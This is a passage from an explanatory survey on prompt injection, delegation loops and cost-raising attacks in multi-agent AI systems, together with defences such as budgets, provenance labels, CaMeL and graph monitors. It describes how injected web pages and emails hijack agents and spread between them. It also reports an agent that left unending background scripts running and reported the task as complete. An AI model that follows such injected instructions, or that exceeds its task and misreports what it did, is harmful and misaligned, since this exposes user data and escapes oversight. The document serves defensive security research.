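| Chain | 83% | 44% | 6.0 |
| Ring | 91% | 52% | 4.9 |
| Tree | 80% | 45% | 5.8 |
| Star | 95% | 75% | 4.0 |
| Random links | 72% | 42% | 6.1 |

A star network has the same shape as an orchestrator with its subagents, so the message can reach every agent in at most two hops from any starting point. According to the paper, the attack also wastes computing resources, but the experiments measure blocked agents and turns, not tokens. Unlike the payload AgentWorm used to waste its host's resources, CORBA needs no tools, because the repetition itself causes the damage.

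Zhou and colleagues tried three existing defences. The first used GPT-4o to check prompts for danger, and it missed the CORBA prompt more often than the simpler one. The second, a monitor that read the agents' messages, stopped fewer than 25% of attacks. The third measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. On Llama 3, perplexity was 1.95 for CORBA and 1.93 for normal messages, too close to tell them apart.

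These results don't show that CORBA is hard to detect, because the two checkers had instructions to look for violence, pornography and general safety hazards, which don't include requests to repeat something. Blocked agents keep producing the same response, so a simple program that counts near-identical messages would have a good chance of detecting the attack. An attacker could vary the wording, but every change risks stopping the prompt from being copied to the next agent.

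### A web page that sends a task in a circle

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested a cycle on newer models. Their attacker controls two websites but none of the agents, which run on the CrewAI framework. The attack, called Telephone Loop, goes as follows:

1. A user wants to read customer reviews before buying a product. The shopping agent follows a link to the attacker's review site.
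2. The site asks for the agent's role and claims that a second agent must verify the visit.
3. The shopping agent delegates this to a research agent, which opens the attacker's other site.
4. That site names the shopping agent and claims that it has a survey to complete. The research agent delegates the survey back.

CrewAI handles a delegation as a tool call, which must receive an answer. The shopping agent is still waiting for that answer when its own task comes back to it. If it delegates again, the first call never gets an answer and the run crashes, so the attack stops the system without keeping it busy for long. Another framework might handle the unanswered call differently, and the agents might pass the task around many times or give up.

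The table shows how often the run crashed, with 12 trials in each cell.

| Model | Standard instructions | With security warnings | With a planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the verification request as suspicious in 92% of its trials and never reached the second site. But without the security warnings, it still told the first site its role. The GPT models never warned the user, even when they resisted. Malla and Siby point out that registering a role, opening a link and handing over a survey are all ordinary steps. A victim would see only a technical error.

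### Attacks that raise the bill

An attacker who wants to run up costs may prefer the task to succeed, because the owner then has less reason to investigate. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one agent, in which a malicious MCP server gets the agent to call the same tool repeatedly and write long outputs before completing the user's task.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, studied networks in which each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest. The agents have different operators, and nobody holds the whole plan. A single malicious agent can raise costs in several ways:

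- It always passes the work to the least capable agent available.
- It tells an honest agent to send the results back, then repeats the request. This is a livelock, in which agents stay active but the task makes no progress.
- It pads the task with text that every later agent has to read.
- It rewrites the task to make itself the coordinator, so that all work has to pass through it.

In tests on GPT-6.1 Sol and a Qwen model, the attacks raised token use by up to 7.7 times and running time by up to 3.2 times. These increases are small compared with those from a runaway delegation tree, but the owner of one agent might easily attribute them to a difficult task.

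### Loops without an attacker

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for accidental loops and confirmed 68 without an effective limit, in 47 projects. The most common kind was a retry loop, in which the program asks the model again every time it produces something unusable. Another 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

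That is about 0.7% of the projects, but the search missed at least seven further loops. It also didn't show whether any of the code that could run forever had actually done so. As evidence from real use, the researchers cite user reports, including one from 2024 about CrewAI agents that delegated endlessly.

Most frameworks offer a limit on steps or turns, but developers sometimes put it in the wrong place. For example, if an agent is limited to ten turns but a second program keeps rejecting its answer and restarting it, the count resets each time. Nested limits also multiply, so three nested loops, each limited to ten rounds, allow 1,000 calls.

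In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a loop that a participant deliberately started by telling two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, the same as six calls in the tree above. Earlier, an apparent loop had alarmed the agents' owner, who shut one of them down, but it turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

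In another result from the study, which may matter more, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Scripts like these keep running after the conversation ends. They don't need to call a model, so a token limit wouldn't stop them.

### Depth limits and budgets

The program limits the depth of delegation by giving each task a number, subtracting one at every delegation and refusing to delegate when the number reaches zero. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, sets the default at three. *InterSAGE* (2026), another proposed protocol, allows a request to lower the limit but not to raise it.

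A depth limit does not restrict how many subtasks each agent can delegate. If each agent delegates ten, a limit of three still allows 1,111 calls. The limit can also stop a harmless task. If a document has to pass through ten specialists in turn, the job takes only ten calls, but the limit ends it after the fourth agent.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing what agents keep in context, replaces the fixed limit with a rule that each agent must delegate strictly less than its own task. The rule is meant to prevent a chain in which each agent passes on its whole task with an identical prompt and none does the work. The paper reports no runaway delegation in its tests. If tasks shrink every time, the chain has to end. But a program can't measure a task written in prose the way it can measure a number, so the guarantee depends on somebody judging the task's size correctly. The rule also doesn't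 cover an agent that splits its work into parallel subtasks, which is how a delegation tree grows.

A budget limits the total directly. Suppose the company allows 400,000 tokens for Anna's request. Each agent uses 10,000 and divides the rest equally among three subtasks.

| Depth | Agents | Budget of each agent | Left for each subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 130,000 | 40,000 |
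| 2 | 9 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 10,000 | 0 |

The tree ends after 40 calls, as it would with a depth limit of three. But the same budget would also allow a chain of 40 specialists, which a depth limit of three would prevent. Dividing the budget can hurt a legitimate task, because an agent has to guess which subtask will be hard, and one subtask may run out of tokens while another has plenty left. Returning unused tokens to the parent would help only if the easy subtasks finish first.

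The program must subtract each share from the parent's budget. Under *AIP*, an agent can't give a subagent a larger budget than its own, but this rule alone wouldn't stop the parent from giving the full 400,000 to each of three subagents. The budget has to be tracked in a common account, preferably by a program that the agents can't edit.

### Recognising a task that comes back

To prevent cycles, the program can give Anna's request an identifier that every subtask inherits, along with a list of the agents still waiting for an answer. It then refuses any delegation to an agent on the list. In Telephone Loop, the research agent would have received an error when it tried to hand the survey back, and the shopping agent could have continued without the reviews.

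This rule can also block useful work. For example, a reviewer may need to ask a writer for a correction while the writer waits for the review. The program could allow two or three returns, or let agents ask questions within an existing task without creating a new one. Each exception gives a malicious agent a few more rounds, but the system can handle a fixed number.

Identifiers don't help against a tree of subtasks, because each subtask is new. They also fail if an agent can start a new request under a new identifier, which happens easily when work leaves the company.

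### A loop between two companies

Suppose the invented company and the operator of the travel agent each limit delegation depth to three. Anna asks for a trip to visit the supplier.

| Step | Company's counter | Travel operator's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Anna asks the orchestrator to book a trip | 0 | – |
| The orchestrator sends the request to the travel agent over A2A | 1 | 0 |
| The travel agent closes the task and emails the company to ask which arrival time is best | – | 1 |
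| The mail reader summarises the email, and the orchestrator opens a new job | 0 | – |
| The orchestrator asks the travel agent which arrival times are available | 1 | 0 |

The travel agent then sends another email, and the last three steps repeat. Neither counter goes above one, because each company sees a series of short, finished jobs. If a round takes five minutes and uses 40,000 of the company's tokens, the loop uses about 11.5 million tokens a day, more than the tree of 1,093 calls does.

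A shared identifier would reveal the loop, but the travel agent would have to copy it into the email, and the mail reader would have to keep it in the summary. An honest operator might forget to include the identifier, and a malicious one would omit it deliberately. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), A2A's opacity makes debugging and assigning liability harder, and production systems will need better audit trails than the protocol guarantees. *InterSAGE* prevents delegation between different customers' agents, which would also rule out the travel agent.

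Laws and colleagues propose a signed record of every step across all the operators, with an auditor that looks for misconduct. In their tests, the system identified the responsible agent in 98% of attacks. However, it works after the event and requires the operators on the route to take part.

The company can protect itself without anyone else's cooperation by setting a small daily budget shared by all jobs that start from outside email. On days with many genuine queries, some would have to wait or go to a person.

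### Why the methods for email and packets don't transfer easily

The internet has had routing loops between organisations for decades. Every data packet carries a time-to-live field with a value of at most 255. Each router subtracts one before forwarding the packet and discards the packet if the value reaches zero. Even if one router in a loop fails to subtract, the others will still bring the value to zero.

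A router forwards the same packet, but an agent reads one message and writes a new one. Unless the program copies the remaining count into the new message, the count restarts, as it did between the two companies. A request can also split into three at each agent, which doesn't happen to an ordinary packet at a router, so a time-to-live of six would end a cycle of agents quickly but still allow the whole tree of 1,093 calls.

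Email is a closer comparison. Each mail server that handles a message adds a line to its header, and a server can reject a message with too many of these lines. The mail standard suggests a threshold of at least 100. This catches a message that servers keep forwarding, but not two out-of-office responders that keep answering each other, because each reply is a new message with few of these lines. Mail programs therefore mark automatic replies and avoid answering them automatically. Agents can't adopt that rule because nearly everything they send is automatic.

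### Rate limits, timeouts and cancellation

A rate limit slows a runaway system and gives people time to notice. At 60 calls a minute, the tree of 1,093 calls takes about 18 minutes. A legitimate task of the same size takes just as long, and other tasks may have to wait behind it. An attacker can cause the same delay by using up the allowance, so each user or outside partner needs a separate one. Rate limits do little against slow loops like the nine-day conversation.

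A timeout ends any task that runs too long, including a genuine but difficult one. It can also make the problem worse if the program retries. Suppose an agent gives up on a subagent and starts another while the first keeps working. If this happens once at each of six levels, up to 64 copies of the lowest task may run. Each agent therefore needs a longer timeout than the agents below it, and all retries should draw on the original budget.

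Cancelling a request has to stop every agent and background process that the request started. If Anna cancels her request and only the orchestrator stops, its subagents may keep working and creating subtasks. The program therefore needs a record of all these agents and processes, including scripts like those in Shapira's study. The company can only ask the travel agent to cancel its part of the work. A2A has a cancelled state for tasks, but the company can't see whether the other operator's agents have really stopped.

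A lease is safer because each agent may work for only a few minutes before it must get its permission renewed. If Anna cancels, the program stops renewing, and even agents that never received the cancellation stop. *AIP* similarly limits authority by giving short-lived subagents tokens that expire within minutes, although an agent with an expired token could still spend money on model calls. The drawback of leases for a deep task is that a brief fault in the renewal service can stop hundreds of agents halfway through. They would have to start again unless they had regularly saved their partial results.

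## Limiting spread across a network of agents

A company can defend against an attack like the supplier's email in three ways. It can try to prevent the first compromise, so that the mail reader never follows the email's instructions. It can try to stop the next hop, so that a compromised mail reader can't steer the orchestrator. It can also limit what a compromised agent can do, for instance with narrower tokens or a small delegation budget.

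A filter on incoming email helps only with the first aim. It does not check the agents' own summaries, the travel agent's itineraries or a poisoned note from last month. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026), a paper listed by ICML, sorts attacks on networks of agents into 14 routes, of which three go through user input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents and three through manipulation of the orchestrator. A filter at the outer edge could at best cover user input and tool results, or half of the routes.

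### The price of suspicious agents

The easiest defence is to tell agents to be careful. The warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses* worked very well, but the paper's tests didn't measure how much ordinary work the warned agents refused. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both security and cooperation.

They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager and a robot engineer. Once the agents had started on a normal research task, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious instruction meant to end in an explosion. Compromised agents passed it on, usually in their own words. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using five older OpenAI models. They compared four defences:

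- Passive instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- A passive "vaccine" gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request.
- An active vaccine gave it a false memory of refusing one and warning its colleagues.

The vaccines described other kinds of harm, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often the agents complied.

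| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The security tax, the loss of cooperation that comes with a defence, was highest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Active instructions prevented every explosion on that model, but its agents followed only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. According to the abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration, but on average only the instructions did, not the vaccines. The active vaccine was also at least as protective as the instructions. Safety instructions backfired on GPT-3.5, where they lowered the share of simulations without an explosion from 86% to about 70%.

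Both measures are crude. A laboratory in which all the agents stopped talking counted as safe, so a defence that stopped all work would have scored 100%. Agents may sometimes be right to refuse an odd request, and following one isn't the same as finishing a project. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple attacks, so an attacker who knew about the vaccines might do better.

### Attackers who know the defence

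In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own rules). In their automated attacks, a program proposes a text, checks how close it came to working, revises it and tries again. They also held a competition with over 500 participants.

Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against adaptive attacks, most of those rates rose above 90%:

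- Spotlighting, which marks text much as Lee and Tiwari's defences did, and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. Over 95% of adaptive attacks succeeded.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three separate filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and a fourth let through 71%.

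A fixed test shows how a defence handles attacks its developers could have seen, but a real attacker can look for one they haven't. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as company policy or as a step the user's task required. Triedman and colleagues' fake error message worked similarly, and an orchestrator has good reason to relay such a step to other agents.

These rates describe what a determined attacker could achieve, and many real attackers would succeed less often. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their program could see the filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a company rarely learns how close the email came to working, though they could practise on their own copy of the same product. All 12 defences also depend on how a model responds to text, and none restricts in advance which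 actions that text can cause.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have done better against people who adapt their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide that action in its final answer.

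Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists recurring rounds of the competition up to August 2026, as well as a bug bounty for attacks on agent software in production. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a related benchmark, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

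A low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would give 3.0% over 15 independent attempts. The measured rate over 15 attempts was 2.0%, perhaps lower because some scenarios resisted every attempt. For an older model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th in a test where the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, so a result for one kind of agent is weak evidence about another.

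The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result must include safeguards outside the model, because Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 3.7% without them. This is still much lower than the 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But the rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest of the four, so resistance doesn't simply increase with each release.

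Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of the same attack repeated.

These tests also provide little evidence about networks, because they measure how one agent responds to outside text. Anthropic had another of its models review the safety assessment of Opus 5. According to that review, the assessment barely covered settings with several agents, and there were preliminary signs that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to study settings with several agents.

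### Checks on messages inside the network

A company can also check what its agents send each other. Nandy tested this on a network of six agents. Even with safety rules in their system prompts, 67% of the agents, or four of the six, could be made to exceed their permitted role in at least one way. Four additional defences reduced the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%:

- Signed messages with a record of provenance cut injection between agents by 91%.
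- Cleaning text as it entered or left each agent cut indirect injection by 78%.
- Limiting each agent's tools to those its role required eliminated privilege escalation.
- A monitor for unusual communication patterns caught 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the orchestrator.

Indirect injection through tool results had succeeded 43% of the time, so after a 78% reduction it would still succeed about 9% of the time. An attacker who knew how the cleaning worked might also find wording that it didn't remove.

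Signatures help against forged messages, but every message in the supplier case was genuine. Only the provenance record can help when a genuine agent relays an attacker's demand.

Filters between agents have an advantage over email filters because the company controls both ends and can require a fixed form with only a few fields. Such a form would keep out the demand for the customer list. If the mail reader can write free text, the demand looks like part of the task, and the filter has to classify the task as reasonable or not.

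### Labels that follow text through a summary

A provenance label lets a program keep track of where text came from, whatever the model makes of it. The label can record which sources may have influenced the text and who may read it. When a model combines texts A and B into a summary S, the program sets

sources(S) = sources(A) ∪ sources(B)

readers(S) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

A summary inherits all the sources of the texts it draws on, but only people allowed to read every one of those texts may read it. Suppose the orchestrator combines Anna's request with the supplier's email. The supplier is now among the summary's sources, so a rule can stop the summary from triggering a query for customer records. If an agent still obtains the customer list, which only staff may read, any file containing the list is also restricted to staff. The program that sends the outbox agent's files can then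 refuse to deliver that file to the supplier, even if every model in the network has followed the email's instructions.

When a summary mixes trusted and untrusted sources, the program has to treat all of it as untrusted, because the email may have influenced any sentence, including one that appears to restate Anna's request. This is safe, but the untrusted label spreads quickly. If 5% of documents come from outside and each summary draws on ten random documents, about 40% of summaries have at least one outside source. If another agent then summarises ten of those summaries at a time, more than 99% of the new summaries do. Staff would soon have to approve nearly everything or stop enforcing the rule.

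There are several ways to keep the label from spreading so far:

- The agent can summarise each source separately, and a program can place the labelled summaries side by side. This prevents mixing, but the agent can't write a sentence that compares two sources.
- A model can label each sentence with its source. This keeps more of the useful detail, but an injection might lead the model to attribute the supplier's demand to Anna.
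- A program can extract a value and check it. If an invoice number matches an open invoice in the company's records, the program can accept that number while the rest of the email stays untrusted.

The last option works well for invoice numbers but not for a supplier's explanation of why an invoice is wrong. Somebody has to read that explanation and decide what to do, and a label can't replace that judgment.

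### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines such labels with a plan that untrusted text can't rewrite. It builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which separates a model that decides on actions from one that reads untrusted material. Following the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a CaMeL agent would handle Anna's invoice query like this:

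1. A planning model reads Anna's request and the descriptions of the tools. Before anyone opens the email, it writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the invoice number, looks up the invoice and drafts a reply.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the email's text as a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs to find something in the email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an invoice number.
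4. The interpreter records that the number came from the email. Before each tool call, it checks the values and their origins against the company's rules.

The supplier's demand might confuse the quarantined model, but it can't add a query for the customer list to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The email can still affect which planned steps run. If the program sends disputes over $10,000 to a manager, the supplier can trigger that step by naming a larger sum. The email can also supply a false bank account number, which the program will process like any other. The rules in step 4 are meant to catch harmful uses of data, but someone has to write them.

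*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, contrasts these rules with a sandbox. A sandbox that allows email can't stop a plausible message from carrying secret data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from. The proposal also points out that writing the plans in Python is a weakness, because features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

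### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the network. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

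The planning models of the orchestrator and the database agent never received this instruction, and their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the injected text, into its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the injected text as an instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

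They also prove that in any hierarchy of at least two agents, if one uses a tool that returns untrusted text, some user request would expose the network. That agent can put the text into an assignment for a subagent, or report it to its parent, which can put it into the next assignment. The proof assumes that agents can pass the result of any tool to any other agent. It doesn't show that most requests would expose the network.

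Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the provided content to the recipient, and the summary would travel as a variable. The notification agent's program can then send the summary without the agent's planning model reading it. The labels travel with the variables, so the company's rules can still apply at the receiving agent.

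The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several subagents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each set-up.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
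| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Putting CaMeL in each agent accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Only about nine attacks then remained across all five models, all of them boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped those too. On the two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, few or no attacks were left to stop.

A score of 0.0% against these fixed attacks would prove little by Nasr and colleagues' standard. The argument that untrusted text never reaches a planning model is better evidence for multi-CaMeL, but it holds only if the interpreter tracks every dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter can miss some dependencies. If an untrusted value decides whether the program changes a variable, the interpreter may still treat that variable as trusted.

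On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With the strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two losses averaged 13.4 points and less than one point, respectively. The researchers reasonably call the additional loss from multi-CaMeL modest, but a company that starts with no such protection would lose about 14 points in total even with these models.

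Most failures happened because a result required a step that nobody had planned. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the fixed program then used without detecting the mismatch.

The design also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. It doesn't yet handle agents that share memory, write to each other as equals or work in loops. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern when the article appeared.

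### Watching the communication graph

Another approach is to let agents communicate freely and look for signs that one of them is compromised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, do this with a graph in which each agent is a node and each line of communication is an edge. After every round of messages, the system works as follows:

1. It converts what each agent has said, and what each pair of agents has exchanged, into vectors.
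2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using those of the agents that write to it. An agent's score therefore depends partly on its neighbours.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts all outgoing edges from the agents it flags, so they can't send messages in the next round.

The researchers trained the detector on conversations in which they knew which agents were malicious. In one test, agents running GPT-4o-mini were connected in a chain and answered common-sense questions while some of them spread false answers. The attack success rate started at 29.1%. After three rounds, it was 45.9% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. In a test with misleading tool results, the rate rose from 3.1% to 36.5% without G-Safeguard but was 3.0% with it.

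G-Safeguard acts only after a round has ended, so it can miss a fast attack. In the supplier case, the list could be gone before the system flagged any agent. The malicious agents in these tests also had instructions to mislead other agents, whereas the company's mail reader would send one bad summary among many good ones, and the records agent's messages would look normal.

Later systems address some of these problems. *BlindGuard* learns to detect anomalies without labelled examples of attacks, according to *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026). *INFA-GUARD*, as described in *OpenEvoShield* (2026), distinguishes attacking agents from agents that an attack has converted. It replaces the attackers but only corrects the output of the converted agents. Correction would suit the mail reader, because the company still needs it. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for malicious behaviour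 in a model's internal activations instead of its messages. This requires access to the activations, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

Attackers can adapt to these systems too. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* warns that differences between message vectors can become unreliable under adaptive attacks. *GroupGuard* (2026) points out that most research studies single malicious agents and overlooks coordinated groups. Several agents that repeat the same false claim may make an honest agent look anomalous.

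False alarms can be disruptive because they quarantine agents that are working properly. If a detector wrongly flags each of five agents in 2% of rounds, and there are 50 rounds a day, the company gets five false alarms a day. Cutting off the travel agent might delay one booking, but cutting off the orchestrator stops everything. To isolate a flagged agent, quarantine also has to block its writes to shared memory and its use of tokens, as well as its messages.

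Decoys can detect attacks without interpreting messages. The security company Tracebit sells fake credentials that trigger an alert when something uses them. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a test in which Tracebit added text designed to trigger an attacking agent's own safety rules. Agents completed at least one attack in 91% of runs without the decoy and 15% with it, and the decoys always raised an alert. These agents were told to attack from the start, so the result may not apply to a hijacked assistant. A fake customer list might still reveal a hijacked assistant, as long as no legitimate job needs the list.

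### Which hop each method breaks

The table applies these methods to the supplier's email.

| Method | Where it could stop the attack | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming email | Before the mail reader | A reworded email, or an itinerary from the travel agent |
| More resistant model | At the mail reader, or at the orchestrator if the summary still looks odd | A request to the records agent that looks routine |
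| Fixed form for summaries | Between the mail reader and the orchestrator | False values in the permitted fields |
| Multi-CaMeL | Between the orchestrator and the records agent | False values, or a harmful step already in the plan |
| Detection on the graph | At later messages from a flagged agent | A theft that finishes within one round |
| Token for invoices only | At the customer database | Anything in the invoices |
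| Reader labels | At the outbox agent | Data in messages to the travel agent, unless the same check applies there |

In a network, the Agents Rule of Two has to apply to any group of agents that can influence each other through free text, as well as to each agent. As SC Media describes it, the rule says that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems, and it can change things outside. The example network already separates these properties, but the attack in the supplier's email still worked because the orchestrator connected the agents.

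### Better models or limits outside the model

One reason to set limits outside the model is that instructions and data reach it as one sequence of text. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. If so, even an excellent model will sometimes fail, and attackers can make many attempts. If an injected email succeeded 0.2% of the time, as single attempts against Opus 5 did, sending it to 10,000 companies would compromise about 20 of them. But if an agent's access token can't open the customer list, an injected email can't make the agent open it, however well the email is written.

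The best counterevidence is how fast models have improved. The failure rate on Anthropic's browser test fell from 31.5% to 3.7% between two models released about two months apart. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without any special design, while CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Better models can also help where a fixed plan can't. A better model may detect that a changed bank account number is suspicious, whereas a program that expects an account number will use whatever number it receives.

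But most of this progress concerns the entry agent. The records agent receives only a routine-looking request, and training it to refuse such requests would again cause the loss of cooperation that Peigné and colleagues measured. The case for outside limits is therefore stronger for customer records and payments, where companies can often say in advance what a job needs.

This defence is weaker for open-ended work, because nobody can plan a research task in advance when each step depends on what the agent finds. Protection then depends more on the model's own judgement. Dziemian and colleagues' competition gave attackers one agent and one turn to influence it, so it doesn't show how well that judgement holds up when the attacker's request arrives from another agent two hops later.
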